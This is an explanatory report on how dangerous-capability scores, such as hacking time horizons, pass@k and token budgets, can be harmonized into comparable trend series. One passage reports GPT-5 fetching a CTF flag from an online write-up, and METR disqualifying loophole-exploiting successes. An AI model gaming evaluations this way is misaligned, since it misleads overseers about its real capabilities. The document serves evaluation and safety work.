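# Making dangerous capability scores comparable across AI models

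## What a reported score measures and when two scores can be compared

A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do something that could cause severe harm, such as breaking into computer networks, helping someone make a biological weapon, or automating the research that leads to more capable AI. An alignment test instead examines whether a model behaves as its developers and users intend. Even a perfectly obedient model can be dangerous if it helps someone cause harm. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, an introduction from the Washington policy institute CSIS, says a capability test should examine what a model can enable a particular actor to accomplish.

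Developers publish their results in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. Government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) run their own tests. Independent evaluators also publish scores. METR, a research nonprofit, is best known for measuring the length of software tasks that models can complete, and the company Irregular tests models on offensive hacking.

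These scores inform decisions about developing and deploying models. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* says the company will not deploy a model that has reached the "High" capability threshold until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks. A model that reaches the "Critical" threshold needs safeguards even during development. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* announced that the company could not rule out Critical hacking ability in its forthcoming model Astra after internal tests and expert assessments. The company paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements.

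A single score shows where one model stands. People preparing defences also need to know how soon a later model will cross a given threshold, so analysts arrange the scores of successive models by date, as a score series, and fit a trend to them. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) revisits a forecast based partly on such a trend. In January 2026, Cotra expected that by the end of the year the best model would succeed about half the time at software tasks that take a human engineer 24 hours. A model released in February was already estimated to succeed half the time at tasks that take about 12 hours, and by early March Cotra considered the forecast much too conservative.

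Some policies base a threshold on the rate of progress. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has a threshold for automated research that the company would consider met if, among other conditions, it observed or expected AI capabilities to advance at double the earlier rate. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) proposes a common threshold for all developers: progress at least five times faster than trend for at least three months. The paper applies this rule to Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, using the company's own version of an index that combines many benchmarks. The model scored 16 points above a predecessor released 134 days earlier. That is a rate of 43.6 points a year, or 2.7 times the baseline rate of 16.4. If, hypothetically, 4 of the 16 points came from a better test setup rather than a more capable model, the ratio would drop to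 2.0.

### Flags, ranges and time horizons

Many hacking scores come from capture-the-flag exercises (CTFs), self-contained puzzles in which the model attacks a prepared target and wins by finding a hidden string of text called the flag. A cyber range is a larger test in which the model must carry out a multi-step attack on a simulated network of machines, services and vulnerabilities. AISI's range "The Last Ones" has 32 steps across roughly 20 machines, and a human expert would need about 20 hours to finish it. The range has no active defenders and contains an intentional attack path, so CAISI (2026), in a joint assessment with AISI of the Chinese model Kimi K3, interprets success on it as the ability to attack small, weakly defended networks.

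A success rate on such tasks means little to someone who does not know how hard the tasks are. The time horizon is an attempt to supply a unit. It is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, that a model completes with a stated probability, usually 50% or 80%. It does not measure how long the model works. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that models are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

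Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced the calculation. They timed skilled people on most of the tasks, and took the geometric mean of the successful times as the task's length. They then ran each model about eight times on every task, marked each run as a success or failure, and fitted a logistic curve:

P(success) = σ(β · (log h − log t))

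Here t is the human time for the task, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) turns any number into a probability. The other two quantities, h and β, come from the fit. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and the probability is 50%, so h is the 50% time horizon. β sets how steeply success falls as tasks grow longer. The probability is 80% when the whole expression inside σ equals ln 4, about 1.39, so the 80% horizon is h · e^(−1.39/β).

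OpenAI's o3 had a 50% horizon of about 110 minutes. With an illustrative β of 0.86, its 80% horizon would be 22 minutes, a fifth as long. Kwa and colleagues found that 50% horizons were four to six times as long as 80% horizons across models. The same runs can therefore be reported as 110 minutes or 22, and a chart that set one evaluator's 50% figures beside another's 80% figures would show a fivefold gap between identical models.

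Horizons have grown roughly exponentially, so analysts fit a straight line to the logarithm of the horizon against release date and express its slope as a doubling time. For two models released Δt apart with horizons h₁ and h₂, the doubling time is Δt · ln 2 / ln(h₂/h₁). Across models from 2019 to early 2025, Kwa and colleagues obtained 207 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240. The 80% horizons gave 204 days. Requiring higher reliability lowered the line but barely changed its slope, which is why doubling times are somewhat more comparable between evaluators than horizons are. For hacking tasks, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports a doubling time of 8 months as estimated in November 2025 and 4.7 months as estimated in February 2026.

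A doubling time estimated from only a few points is unreliable. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of about five hours, and Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, had one of about 12 hours, which implies a doubling time of two months. But Cotra gives a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for the later figure. If the earlier figure stays at five hours, the doubling time is 30 months at the low end of that interval and 20 days at the high end.

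The unit is also uneven. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that difficulty for AI rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans take. It found that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes. A model therefore gets from 3 minutes to 30 much more easily than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains. There are also too few long tasks, and METR warns that figures above 16 hours are unreliable on the suite it introduced in January 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) described the abilities that matter for AI research as getting harder to measure.

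### The protocol behind a score

A score depends on both the model and the protocol, meaning everything else about how the evaluator produced the number. Z.ai, the developer of GLM-5.2, placed the model's coding ability roughly between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. CAISI put it significantly below the older Opus 4.6 on a software benchmark that CAISI had written and that could not have been in the model's training data. Readers cannot put either assessment on a trend line until they know the protocol behind it.

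| Field | What it settles |
|---|---|
| Checkpoint and safeguards | Which saved version of the model ran, at what reasoning setting, with refusals and filters on or off |
| Task list | Which tasks count, and from which version of the suite |
| Scaffold and tools | The software around the model: prompts, tools, memory and the loop in which it acts |
| Inference budget | The limit on tokens (the units of text a model reads and writes), turns, time or money in one attempt |
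| Attempts | How many independent tries the model gets at each task |
| Grading | What counts as success, and which successes reviewers strike out |
| Averaging | How results from many attempts and tasks become one number |

A score depends on the model's checkpoint, safeguards, scaffold and token budget, as well as which model was tested. AISI tested two checkpoints of Claude Mythos Preview, and only the newer one completed both of AISI's cyber ranges. For the Kimi K3 comparison, AISI and CAISI tested closed US models with system-level safeguards disabled, so those scores are for systems that ordinary customers cannot use. The scaffold can determine whether an ability shows up at all, and a larger token budget can raise the same model's score.

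A score depends partly on whether the evaluator counts successes achieved by cheating. A CTF checker tests only whether the submitted flag is correct, and CAISI found OpenAI's GPT-5 using a command-line tool to fetch a flag from an online write-up of the exercise. An evaluator who relies on the checker will count that as a success, but one who reads the transcripts will disqualify it. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) reports that METR's first-pass results for GPT-5.4 implied a time horizon of about 13 hours, which fell to about 6 hours after reviewers disqualified the successes that exploited loopholes.

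How an evaluator combines repeated attempts can change a result even more. In ten attempts at the range "The Last Ones", Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average and finished once. An evaluator could report that as 53% of steps, as a 10% completion rate, or as a range the model has solved. A single report can also mix these conventions. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* gives an average success rate of 59% for one suite, but for another it gives the number of challenges the model solved at least once, which was 20 of 22.

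Two scores are safely comparable when all seven fields match. They can also be comparable when a field differs, if someone has checked that the difference does not affect the conclusion. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* matched models that anyone can download with earlier closed models that performed similarly, using 70 tasks and 2.5 million tokens per attempt. The matches stayed the same when AISI used its full suite of 96 tasks and 50 million tokens. This check supports the matches, but it does not justify combining success rates from the two setups in one series.

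### Equal conditions or best performance

The protocol a series needs depends on what its builder wants to find out. A fixed-protocol series compares models under equal conditions. The evaluator tests every model in the same way, even if that understates what some of them can do. If the builder instead wants to know how much each model can do with the best available setup, the series should be a best-effort one, in which the evaluator uses the strongest setup available for each model. OpenAI draws much the same line between controlled comparisons and claims about capability under strong elicitation, where elicitation is the effort to get a model to show its full ability.

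AISI's hacking horizons form a fixed-protocol series. AISI gives every model a simple scaffold and at most 2.5 million tokens per task, and accepts that this understates what recent models can do. It also needs the token cap because, without it, the newest models succeed so often that AISI could not calculate a horizon for them.

A best-effort series comes closer to measuring what a capable attacker could achieve, which is what most thresholds are about. But the setup improves along with the models. In a hypothetical case, one model scores 30% with a plain scaffold and its successor scores 50% with a better one. If the successor would have scored 40% with the plain scaffold, half of the 20-point rise comes from the scaffold. The series still correctly shows what each model could do with the tools available at the time, but its slope no longer measures how fast the models themselves improved.

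Evaluators disagree over which kind of series to prioritize, and in practice they often mix them. METR uses the same task suite and analysis method for all models, but it first tries each model on a small development set, chooses a scaffold that suits that model and fixes spurious failures.

### What to do with a score that does not match

Harmonization means making all the scores in a series reflect one protocol. When a score comes from a different protocol, the person building the series can convert it, re-run the test, leave the score out, or flag it.

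A score can be converted from one protocol to another only if the relation between them is known. Sometimes the conversion is arithmetic. Anyone with a model's task-by-task results can recompute its success rate on the tasks that two versions of a suite share, and AISI used only 70 of its 96 tasks to allow historical comparisons. Similarly, anyone with β can turn a 50% horizon into an 80% one. No such formula exists for a change of scaffold or budget, so the builder needs bridge models, which have scores under both protocols, and has to assume that the score of a model tested under only one would have shifted as theirs did. That assumption is weakest at the frontier because, according to AISI, recent models benefit disproportionately from higher token limits.

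Re-running the old model avoids the assumption but requires access to that model, a scaffold it can operate, the tasks, and time. A METR evaluation involves around 1,000 runs followed by human review of suspicious successes, and typically takes at least one to two weeks. When METR (2026) moved to a larger task suite and new evaluation software, it re-estimated only 14 of the 33 models in its earlier series. Some of the others were no longer publicly available. GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 would have needed significant changes to the scaffold, so the protocol would not have been quite the same. Others had been too far from the frontier at release to affect the trend.

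Leaving a score out is easy, but the builder needs to set the rule for doing so before looking at the trend, because dropping an inconvenient model can distort the trend just as a bad conversion can. Flagging a doubtful score keeps it on the chart and shows its weakness. CAISI plotted Kimi K3 on its capability chart with a wider error bar than the other models, explaining that the estimate rested on one benchmark of 41 tasks. In either case, the builder can measure how much the choice matters by fitting the trend with and without the doubtful score. AISI repeated its fit with each model left out in turn, and its estimated doubling time of 4.7 months stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months.

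## Number of attempts and the pass@k conventions

A language model's output is partly random, so a model that fails a hacking exercise once may solve it on the next try. Evaluators therefore run each task several times and combine the results into one score. Pass@1 is the share of attempts that succeed, averaged over tasks. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds, also averaged over tasks. For a majority-vote score, or consensus@k, the evaluator collects k answers to a question and grades only the most common one.

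Developers use all of these conventions. According to a July 2025 comparison by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, Anthropic reported pass@30 for hacking exercises and pass@5 for long-form virology tasks. OpenAI reported pass@12 for hacking exercises, often pass@1 for tests of AI self-improvement, and consensus@32 for multiple-choice questions on biological risk. Developers have since used other values of k. *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, covers about fifteen hacking benchmarks, including an Anthropic test on smart contracts scored at pass@8 and a set of OpenAI cyber ranges scored at pass@16.

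Pass@k would be useless for multiple-choice questions, because a model that guesses at random among four options gets at least one of 32 answers right 99.99% of the time. A majority vote (consensus@k) avoids this problem, but it does not always improve on a single answer. If a model has a 60% chance of answering a two-option question correctly, a vote among three answers raises that chance to 65%, but a 40% chance falls to 35%. Consensus@k can never exceed pass@k on the same answers, because the most common answer cannot be right unless at least one answer is.

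### Estimating pass@k

The simplest way to measure pass@k is to run k attempts at each task and count the tasks the model solves at least once, but the result is noisy. For example, Kimi K3's one success in ten attempts at "The Last Ones" would count as a pass@10 of 100%. If the model's true success rate is 10%, its true pass@10 is 1 − 0.9^10, or 65%.

Evaluators get steadier estimates by running more than k attempts. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen and colleagues, 2021) proposed the formula that is now standard. For a task with c successes in n attempts,

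pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. The fraction is the chance that k attempts, drawn at random from the n without repetition, are all failures. For Kimi K3, n is 10 and c is 1. At k = 5 the fraction is 126/252, so pass@5 is 50%. That makes sense, because the one success is as likely to be among the five drawn attempts as among the other five. With a whole suite, the evaluator does this for each task and averages the results.

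Chen and colleagues found that putting the measured success rate, c/n, into 1 − (1 − p)^k consistently underestimates pass@k, and that the gap does not fully close even when n is more than five times k. For example, a task with a true success rate of 10% has a true pass@10 of 65%. On average, an evaluator using this formula will get 49% from 10 attempts and 59% from 30, a 10-point difference for the same model caused only by the number of attempts.

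According to *Beyond Pass@k* (2026), the standard formula requires that the attempts be independent draws from the model and that n be reasonably large relative to k. The paper mainly criticizes evaluators who take n to be the number of test cases that one program has to pass, which wrongly treats a program that passes eight of ten tests as eight successes in ten attempts. Attempts are not independent if the model can read notes from its earlier tries, or if one server failure spoils several runs.

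### Why an average pass@1 does not determine pass@k

Suppose a model has an average pass@1 of 50%. If it solves each task on half of its attempts, its pass@10 is 1 − 0.5^10, or 99.9%. If it always solves half the tasks and never solves the others, its pass@10 is still 50%, because extra attempts don't help. *Planning In Natural Language Improves LLM Search For Code Generation* (2024) describes the pass@k of a suite as an average of curves, one per task. Each curve is 1 − (1 − p)^k, where p is the success rate on that task. Pass@k therefore depends heavily on how success rates are spread across tasks, which the average pass@1 doesn't show.

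The average does set limits. On any single task, (1 − p)^k is at most 1 − p, because multiplying by a number between 0 and 1 cannot make it larger. Pass@k is therefore at least p on every task, and so at least the average pass@1 over the suite. The upper limit comes from the shape of the curve. Each additional point of success rate raises 1 − (1 − p)^k by less than the point before, so the curve flattens as p rises. For a curve of this shape, the average of the values never exceeds the value at the average, a result known as Jensen's inequality. Pass@k is therefore highest when every task has the same success rate. For independent attempts, this gives

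average pass@1 ≤ pass@k ≤ 1 − (1 − average pass@1)^k

The two models with an average pass@1 of 50% sit exactly at these limits.

If a developer publishes only a pass@k of P, the same inequality implies that the average pass@1 lies between 1 − (1 − P)^(1/k) and P. For example, a score of 80% at pass@12 could mean an average pass@1 anywhere from about 12.5% to 80%. If another developer reports 40% at pass@1 on the same tasks, its model could be anywhere from half to about three times as reliable as the first.

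The upper limit fails if the evaluator selects favourable attempts. According to a description by OpenAI that Epoch AI reproduced, OpenAI runs 16 attempts at each of its hacking exercises and records pass@12 "over the best set of rollouts". If OpenAI chooses the best 12 attempts separately for each exercise, the chosen set will include a success whenever any of the 16 attempts succeeds, so the score is actually pass@16. With a success rate of 5% on every exercise, ordinary pass@12 is 46% and the score with selection is 56%. An 80% score could then reflect an average pass@1 as low as 9.6%. If OpenAI instead picks one set of 12 for all exercises, the score is still inflated, but by less. The limit can also fail without selection if the model learns from its earlier attempts.

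Some pass@k scores combine attempts from several models. In Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, a chart for CyberGym, a benchmark of known vulnerabilities in real software, includes a "pass@120" score. Anthropic obtained it by pooling 30 attempts from each of four Claude models. The score helps show what an attacker with access to all four could do, but it does not belong in a series of scores for individual models.

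### What task-by-task results make possible

If an evaluator publishes the number of successes (c) and attempts (n) for every task, anyone can compute pass@k for each k up to n, on any subset of the tasks. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Cybench* page covers Cybench, a public set of hacking exercises, and lists the fraction of each task's steps solved by each of eight older models. Readers can use these figures to recompute averages for a different list of tasks, but they can't compute pass@k because the page doesn't give the number of successes.

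An analyst who has only two summary scores can estimate others by assuming a shape for the spread of success rates. The usual choice is a beta distribution, which covers the range from 0 to 1 and has two parameters, a and b. Depending on their values, it can put most tasks near the middle or most of them near the two ends. The average success rate is a/(a + b), and

pass@k = 1 − [b/(a+b)] · [(b+1)/(a+b+1)] · … · [(b+k−1)/(a+b+k−1)]

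When a and b are both 1, all success rates are equally common, the average is 50%, and pass@10 is 91%. When both are 0.1, the average is still 50%, but the model nearly always solves some tasks and almost never solves others, and pass@10 is 62%.

Claude Sonnet 4.5's results on Cybench provide a check. Anthropic reported an average pass@1 of 60%, and *Building AI for cyber defenders* (Anthropic, 2025) gives a pass@10 of 76.5%. Setting a to 0.21 and b to 0.14 reproduces the pass@1 exactly and gives a pass@10 of 76.4%. The same values predict a pass@30 of 81%, consistent with Anthropic's reported figure of above 80%. The pass@1 alone would have limited the pass@30 only to between 60% and almost 100%.

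One successful check does not show that the method is reliable for much larger k. The beta distribution gives every task a nonzero chance of success, so the predicted pass@k approaches 100% as k grows. If a suite contains a broken task, or one that the model cannot solve, the true curve levels off below 100%. The method also assumes that the two scores come from the same tasks with the same grading, but developers do not always keep these fixed.

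### Anthropic's Cybench scores

Cybench consists of 40 professional-level capture-the-flag tasks from four competitions. Anthropic's system cards include Cybench results for successive models, but the task list and the type of score have both changed.

| Model and date of card | Tasks run | Reported score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | 34 | 15 tasks solved at least once (44%) |
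| Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, May 2025 | 39 | 22 tasks solved by each (56%), at pass@30 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | 37 | Above 80% at pass@30 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | 39 | 82% at pass@1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 37 | 93% at pass@1, 100% at pass@30 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, February 2026 | 37 | 90% at pass@1, 100% at pass@30 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | 35 | 100% at pass@1 |

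The early scores give little information about reliability. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score of 15 tasks counts every task it solved at least once, and Anthropic noted that it solved them "with varying rates of success". For Opus 4, Anthropic reported 22 of 39 tasks in a section that uses pass@30. By the backwards calculation, its average pass@1 could be anywhere from 2.7% to 56%.

The change from pass@30 to pass@1 in November 2025 hid a large improvement on Cybench. The headline scores rose only from just over 80% for Sonnet 4.5, measured at pass@30, to 82% for Opus 4.5, measured at pass@1. Anthropic reported that the pass@1 score rose from 60% to 82%. The change is easy to miss because the introduction to the hacking tests in the Opus 4.5 card still describes the results as pass@30, and only the Cybench paragraph labels that score as pass@1.

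Outside evaluators' figures can differ from Anthropic's by even more. Princeton's *Cybench* leaderboard lists Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 17.5% on all 40 tasks, averaged over two runs, while Anthropic's card reports 44%. The number of attempts could explain the whole gap, since an average pass@1 of 17.5% is compatible with a pass@10 of up to 85%. Anthropic also ran fewer tasks and used its own agent tools, which may have contributed. The two evaluators even ranked the models differently, with Princeton placing the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet ahead at 20% and Anthropic placing it behind, with 14 tasks solved to Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 15. Each difference is a single task, which is far too little to support a ranking.

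### How one model came to have three pass@1 scores

The later cards are not fully comparable even though they all use pass@1. Anthropic reported a score of 82% for Opus 4.5 in that model's own card, 79% in the card for Opus 4.6, and 89% in a chart in the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview. The number of tasks fell from 39 to 37 and then to 35, which Anthropic attributed mainly to infrastructure problems.

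Dropping tasks cannot account for all of these changes. An average of 82% over 39 tasks is equivalent to 32 solved tasks. If Opus 4.5 had always solved the two tasks that Anthropic dropped, it would have averaged 81% on the remaining 37, which is still above 79%. The later rise is also too large to be explained this way. An average of 79% over 37 tasks is equivalent to 29.2 solved tasks, so if the model had never solved the next two tasks dropped, it would have averaged 84% on the remaining 35, not 89%. Both calculations assume that each shorter list is part of the longer one. As a further reason for the later rise, Anthropic said it had found grading errors that marked successful submissions as incorrect.

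The correction matters most at the end of the series. With Opus 4.6's original score of 93%, the chart would show a seven-point gain from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview, but both models score 100% in the corrected chart.

The same chart uses 10 attempts per task for Mythos Preview and 30 for the other three models. For pass@1, this difference affects only the precision, because the expected share of successes does not depend on the number of attempts. Mythos Preview succeeded in all 350 of its attempts, which is enough to conclude with 95% confidence that its average failure rate on these tasks is below 0.9%. A count of tasks solved at least once would have favoured the models with 30 attempts. An evaluator also cannot compute pass@30 from 10 attempts, because the formula requires n to be at least k.

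When some tasks are missing, even a perfect score leaves the result on the full benchmark uncertain. If a model averages S on m of the 40 tasks, its score on all 40 must lie between mS/40 and (mS + 40 − m)/40. Mythos Preview scored 100% on 35 tasks, so its full score would be between 87.5% and 100%. Some trackers may count missing tasks as failures. TakeoverBench, a website that follows dangerous capabilities, lists Sonnet 4.5 at 55%, while Anthropic reports 60% on 37 tasks. Anthropic's figure is equivalent to about 22 solved tasks, and 22 out of 40 is 55%.

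By 2026, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 had both reached 100% on Cybench at pass@30, while their pass@1 scores were still 90% and 93%. Anthropic declared the test saturated, meaning that scores were too close to the maximum to separate models. As models improve, pass@30 nears its maximum long before pass@1 does. If a model's success rate on every task rises from 1% to 10%, its pass@30 rises from 26% to 96%. A further rise from 10% to 60% adds only 4 points to pass@30 but 50 to pass@1. Mythos Preview later reached the maximum at pass@1 as well, and Anthropic concluded that Cybench was no longer informative enough about the best models.

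### Which of these scores can share a line

The published figures support three separate lines:

- **Pass@1 on 37 tasks, before the grading correction:** Sonnet 4.5 at 60%, Opus 4.5 at 79%, Sonnet 4.6 at 90% and Opus 4.6 at 93%.
- **Pass@1 on 35 tasks, after the correction:** Opus 4.5 at 89%, Sonnet 4.6 at 96%, and Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview both at 100%.
- **Pass@10 on 37 tasks:** Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 35.9% and Sonnet 4.5 at 76.5%.

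The results for Claude 3.7 Sonnet (15 of 34 tasks) and Opus 4 (22 of 39) don't belong on any of these lines. Three models appear on both pass@1 lines and could serve as bridge models, but Opus 4.6 is less useful for this because its corrected score is at the ceiling.

Scores with different k can still be used to rank two models if the higher-scoring model had fewer attempts. In its October 2025 post, Anthropic reported that Sonnet 4.5 succeeded more often with one attempt per task than Opus 4.1 did with ten. Extra attempts can't lower a model's score, so Sonnet 4.5 must also be ahead when both models get one attempt, and when both get ten. These two scores don't show exactly how far ahead it is in either case.

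### When a high k matches the threat

Anthropic argues that many attempts better capture what a motivated attacker or defender would do. On CyberGym, Sonnet 4.5 reproduced 28.9% of the vulnerabilities with one attempt and a spending limit of $2. With 30 attempts and no such limit, it reproduced 66.7%, at a cost of about $45 per task. Removing the limit may also have raised the score, but Anthropic reports that the 30-attempt runs cost an average of $1.53 per attempt, below the earlier $2 limit, so the extra attempts probably explain most of the difference.

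A pass@30 score fairly describes an attacker who can retry easily, can recognise a success and loses nothing by failing. Someone searching for a flaw in a copy of a program on their own computer is in this position, because a crash or a working exploit shows which attempt succeeded and nobody else sees the failures.

In an attack on a live network, however, a failed attempt may alert the defenders. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p, and each failure permanently locks the attacker out with probability d. The chance of ever succeeding is then p/(p + (1 − p)·d). With p at 5% and d at 20%, this is 21%. The pass@30 for the same task, which ignores the risk of a lockout, is 79%.

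The value of extra attempts also depends on the attacker's skill. In the cards for several models, Anthropic cautioned that success with many attempts may not directly help novices who need the model to do everything, though it could still help experts. The problem is greater in biology, where no flag confirms a correct answer. A novice with five candidate protocols for producing a virus might have to try each one in a laboratory to find out which works, so pass@1 is the more relevant score for them. A trained virologist who can reject the faulty protocols by reading them comes closer to the pass@5 score.

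## Token, time and turn limits

A model attacking a network works in turns, running a command, reading the result and choosing the next command. It may continue for hours, so evaluators limit each attempt with an inference budget. A model that reaches the limit before it finds the flag fails, even if it was one command away.

### How a limit enters the score

McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, put this into a formula. For each successful attempt they logged κ, the number of tokens the model had used when it first succeeded. For tasks that a model either solves or does not, the score at a budget of t tokens is

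score(t) = (number of attempts with κ ≤ t) / (number of all attempts)

Suppose a model makes five attempts at a task. Four succeed, after 1, 2, 8 and 30 million tokens, and the fifth never does. The score is 40% with a budget of 2.5 million tokens, 60% with 10 million and 80% with 50 million. An evaluator who runs long attempts can work out the score at every smaller budget, as long as the model does not pace itself according to the limit. Short attempts do not show what the score would be at larger budgets.

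Converting between token, time and turn limits requires measurement. McFadyen and colleagues estimated from their own runs that a limit of 250 turns on SWE-Bench Pro, a software engineering benchmark, allows about 16 million tokens. That is about 64,000 tokens per turn, far more than a model writes in one command, because the total includes the text the model rereads at every turn. A turn limit therefore gives a larger token budget to a model that keeps a longer history. A time limit favours a model whose provider runs it on faster hardware.

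The stated budget may also be more than a model can use. Models can read only a certain amount of text at once, and a long attempt eventually exceeds that amount. McFadyen and colleagues had the model summarize its earlier turns whenever the text passed 130,000 tokens. Without a method like this, raising the budget to 50 million tokens may change little.

Limits cut off the longest tasks first. AISI's *More compute, more capability* compares the time a skilled person needs for a task with the fewest tokens any tested model needed to solve it. It covers 78 hacking tasks and 211 of METR's software tasks. Token use scaled as human time to a power between 0.7 and 1.0. Tasks that take a person a minute took models thousands of tokens, and tasks that take an hour took millions. No model completed AISI's range "The Last Ones", which takes an expert about 20 hours, with a budget below 30 million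 tokens.

### Larger budgets in hacking tests

Evaluators used to keep budgets small because larger ones rarely changed the result. Older models lost track of their work or failed to recover from mistakes, and soon stopped making progress. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published in March 2026, describes an experiment with Irregular in which larger budgets did change the result.

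AISI and Irregular each tested models released before and during November 2025 on a subset of their private hacking tasks. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt, and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns. Larger budgets raised success rates for both older and newer models, but the newer ones gained more. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

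In AISI's tests, each doubling of the token budget raised the success rate by roughly the same number of percentage points. Going from 10 million to 50 million tokens therefore adds about as much as going from 1 million to 5 million, but uses ten times as many extra tokens. In AISI's example, a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens might reach 30% with 50 million, which would be about 5.4 points for each of 4.6 doublings. AISI notes that such an increase could take a model across a capability threshold.

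AISI noted that its experiment covered only hacking and could not precisely separate the scaffold's contribution to the gain from the model's. Models with the same type of scaffold differed in how well they used the extra tokens, which suggests that the model matters. AISI also noted that its samples were large enough to show that success rises with the token budget, but too small to estimate the true success rates precisely.

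McFadyen and colleagues later examined ten models on 71 hacking exercises, and all ten were still improving at the 50-million-token limit. However, they set a low bar, counting a model as improving if its latest gains were at least 1 point per tenfold increase in budget, or 0.3 points per doubling.

They also tested six models on five benchmarks outside hacking, with mixed results. The last column of the table below shows each gain divided by the number of doublings between the usual budget and the larger one.

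| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Average gain (points) | Gain per doubling (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 3.5 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 1.9 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 2.8 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 0.3 |
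| HealthBench (medical questions) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.03 |

TerminalBench scores rose nearly as much per doubling of the budget as FrontierMath scores. They seem insensitive to the budget only because it grew by less than half a doubling. HealthBench scores hardly changed with a budget 625 times as large, so an evaluator cannot assume that the hacking results carry over to biology or medicine.

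The budget per attempt also matters when comparing scores with different numbers of attempts. Thirty attempts limited to 2.5 million tokens each (pass@30) can use 75 million tokens on one task, more than a single attempt limited to 50 million. McFadyen and colleagues kept the total budget fixed and compared one long attempt with ten attempts a tenth as long. On TerminalBench, the average score was 66% with the long attempt and 72% with the ten short ones. But on FrontierMath, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 all did better with the single long attempt, though the test had only 12 problems.

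### Why the slope of a trend depends on the budget

If every doubling adds the same number of points, a model's score is

score = a + b · d

where a is its score at some base budget, d is the number of times the evaluator doubles that budget, and b is the gain per doubling. The formula works only in the middle of the scale, since no score can pass 100%.

Suppose model A has a = 30 and b = 2, and its successor B has a = 35 and b = 5. At the base budget they score 30 and 35, a difference of 5 points. At sixteen times that budget, d is 4 and they score 38 and 55, a difference of 17 points. If B came out a year after A, an evaluator using the base budget would correctly report progress of 5 points a year, and one using the larger budget would correctly report 17.

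The difference between any two models is the difference in a plus d times the difference in b. The slope of the line changes with the budget because b has risen from one generation to the next. If b were the same for every model, a larger budget would raise the whole line without changing its slope. McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models solved more of the hard hacking exercises and solved them more consistently, gains that show up mostly at large budgets. The newer models also needed fewer tokens for the exercises they could solve, which helps at small budgets.

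Mixing budgets within a series can distort a comparison more than choosing the wrong budget. If an evaluator tested A at the base budget and B at sixteen times that budget, the scores would be 30 and 55. The apparent gain of 25 points would be larger than the real gain at either budget.

A higher token limit can make a model's measured time horizon much longer. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* describes a separate series of hacking time horizons by Lyptus Research. In that series, GPT-5.3 Codex had a 50% horizon of 3.1 hours with 2 million tokens and 10.5 hours with 10 million. That increase equals ten months of progress at the series' recent doubling time of 5.7 months.

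### AISI's hacking time horizons

AISI calculates its time horizons from its suite of narrow cyber tasks, which each test a specific skill in a self-contained setting. Human experts were timed on just over a third of the tasks, and AISI relies on experts' estimates for the rest. It mainly reports the 80% horizon, which was 16 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5. AISI fits its trend only to the models that were the most capable when they appeared. It tests every model with a cap of 2.5 million tokens per task, which keeps the horizons measurable and comparable.

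Between November 2025 and February 2026, AISI's estimated doubling time for the 80% horizon fell from 8 months to 4.7, close to the 4.2 months it calculated from METR's software results. AISI calls the change an acceleration, but it also notes that the February fit begins in late 2024, when reasoning models emerged, and that the earlier estimates used fewer models. It is unclear from AISI's account whether the tasks or the fitting method also changed.

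The choice of starting date could produce much of the difference. Suppose horizons doubled every 12 months during 2023 and 2024, and every 4.7 months during 2025. That makes 2 doublings in the first two years and 2.6 in the third, or one every 7.9 months on average. An analyst who started in January 2023 would report that average, and one who started in January 2025 would report 4.7 months, using the same data. Progress in this example sped up at the end of 2024, not between the two analyses. Lyptus Research's series has a similar split, with a doubling time of 9.8 months since 2019 and 5.7 months since 2024.

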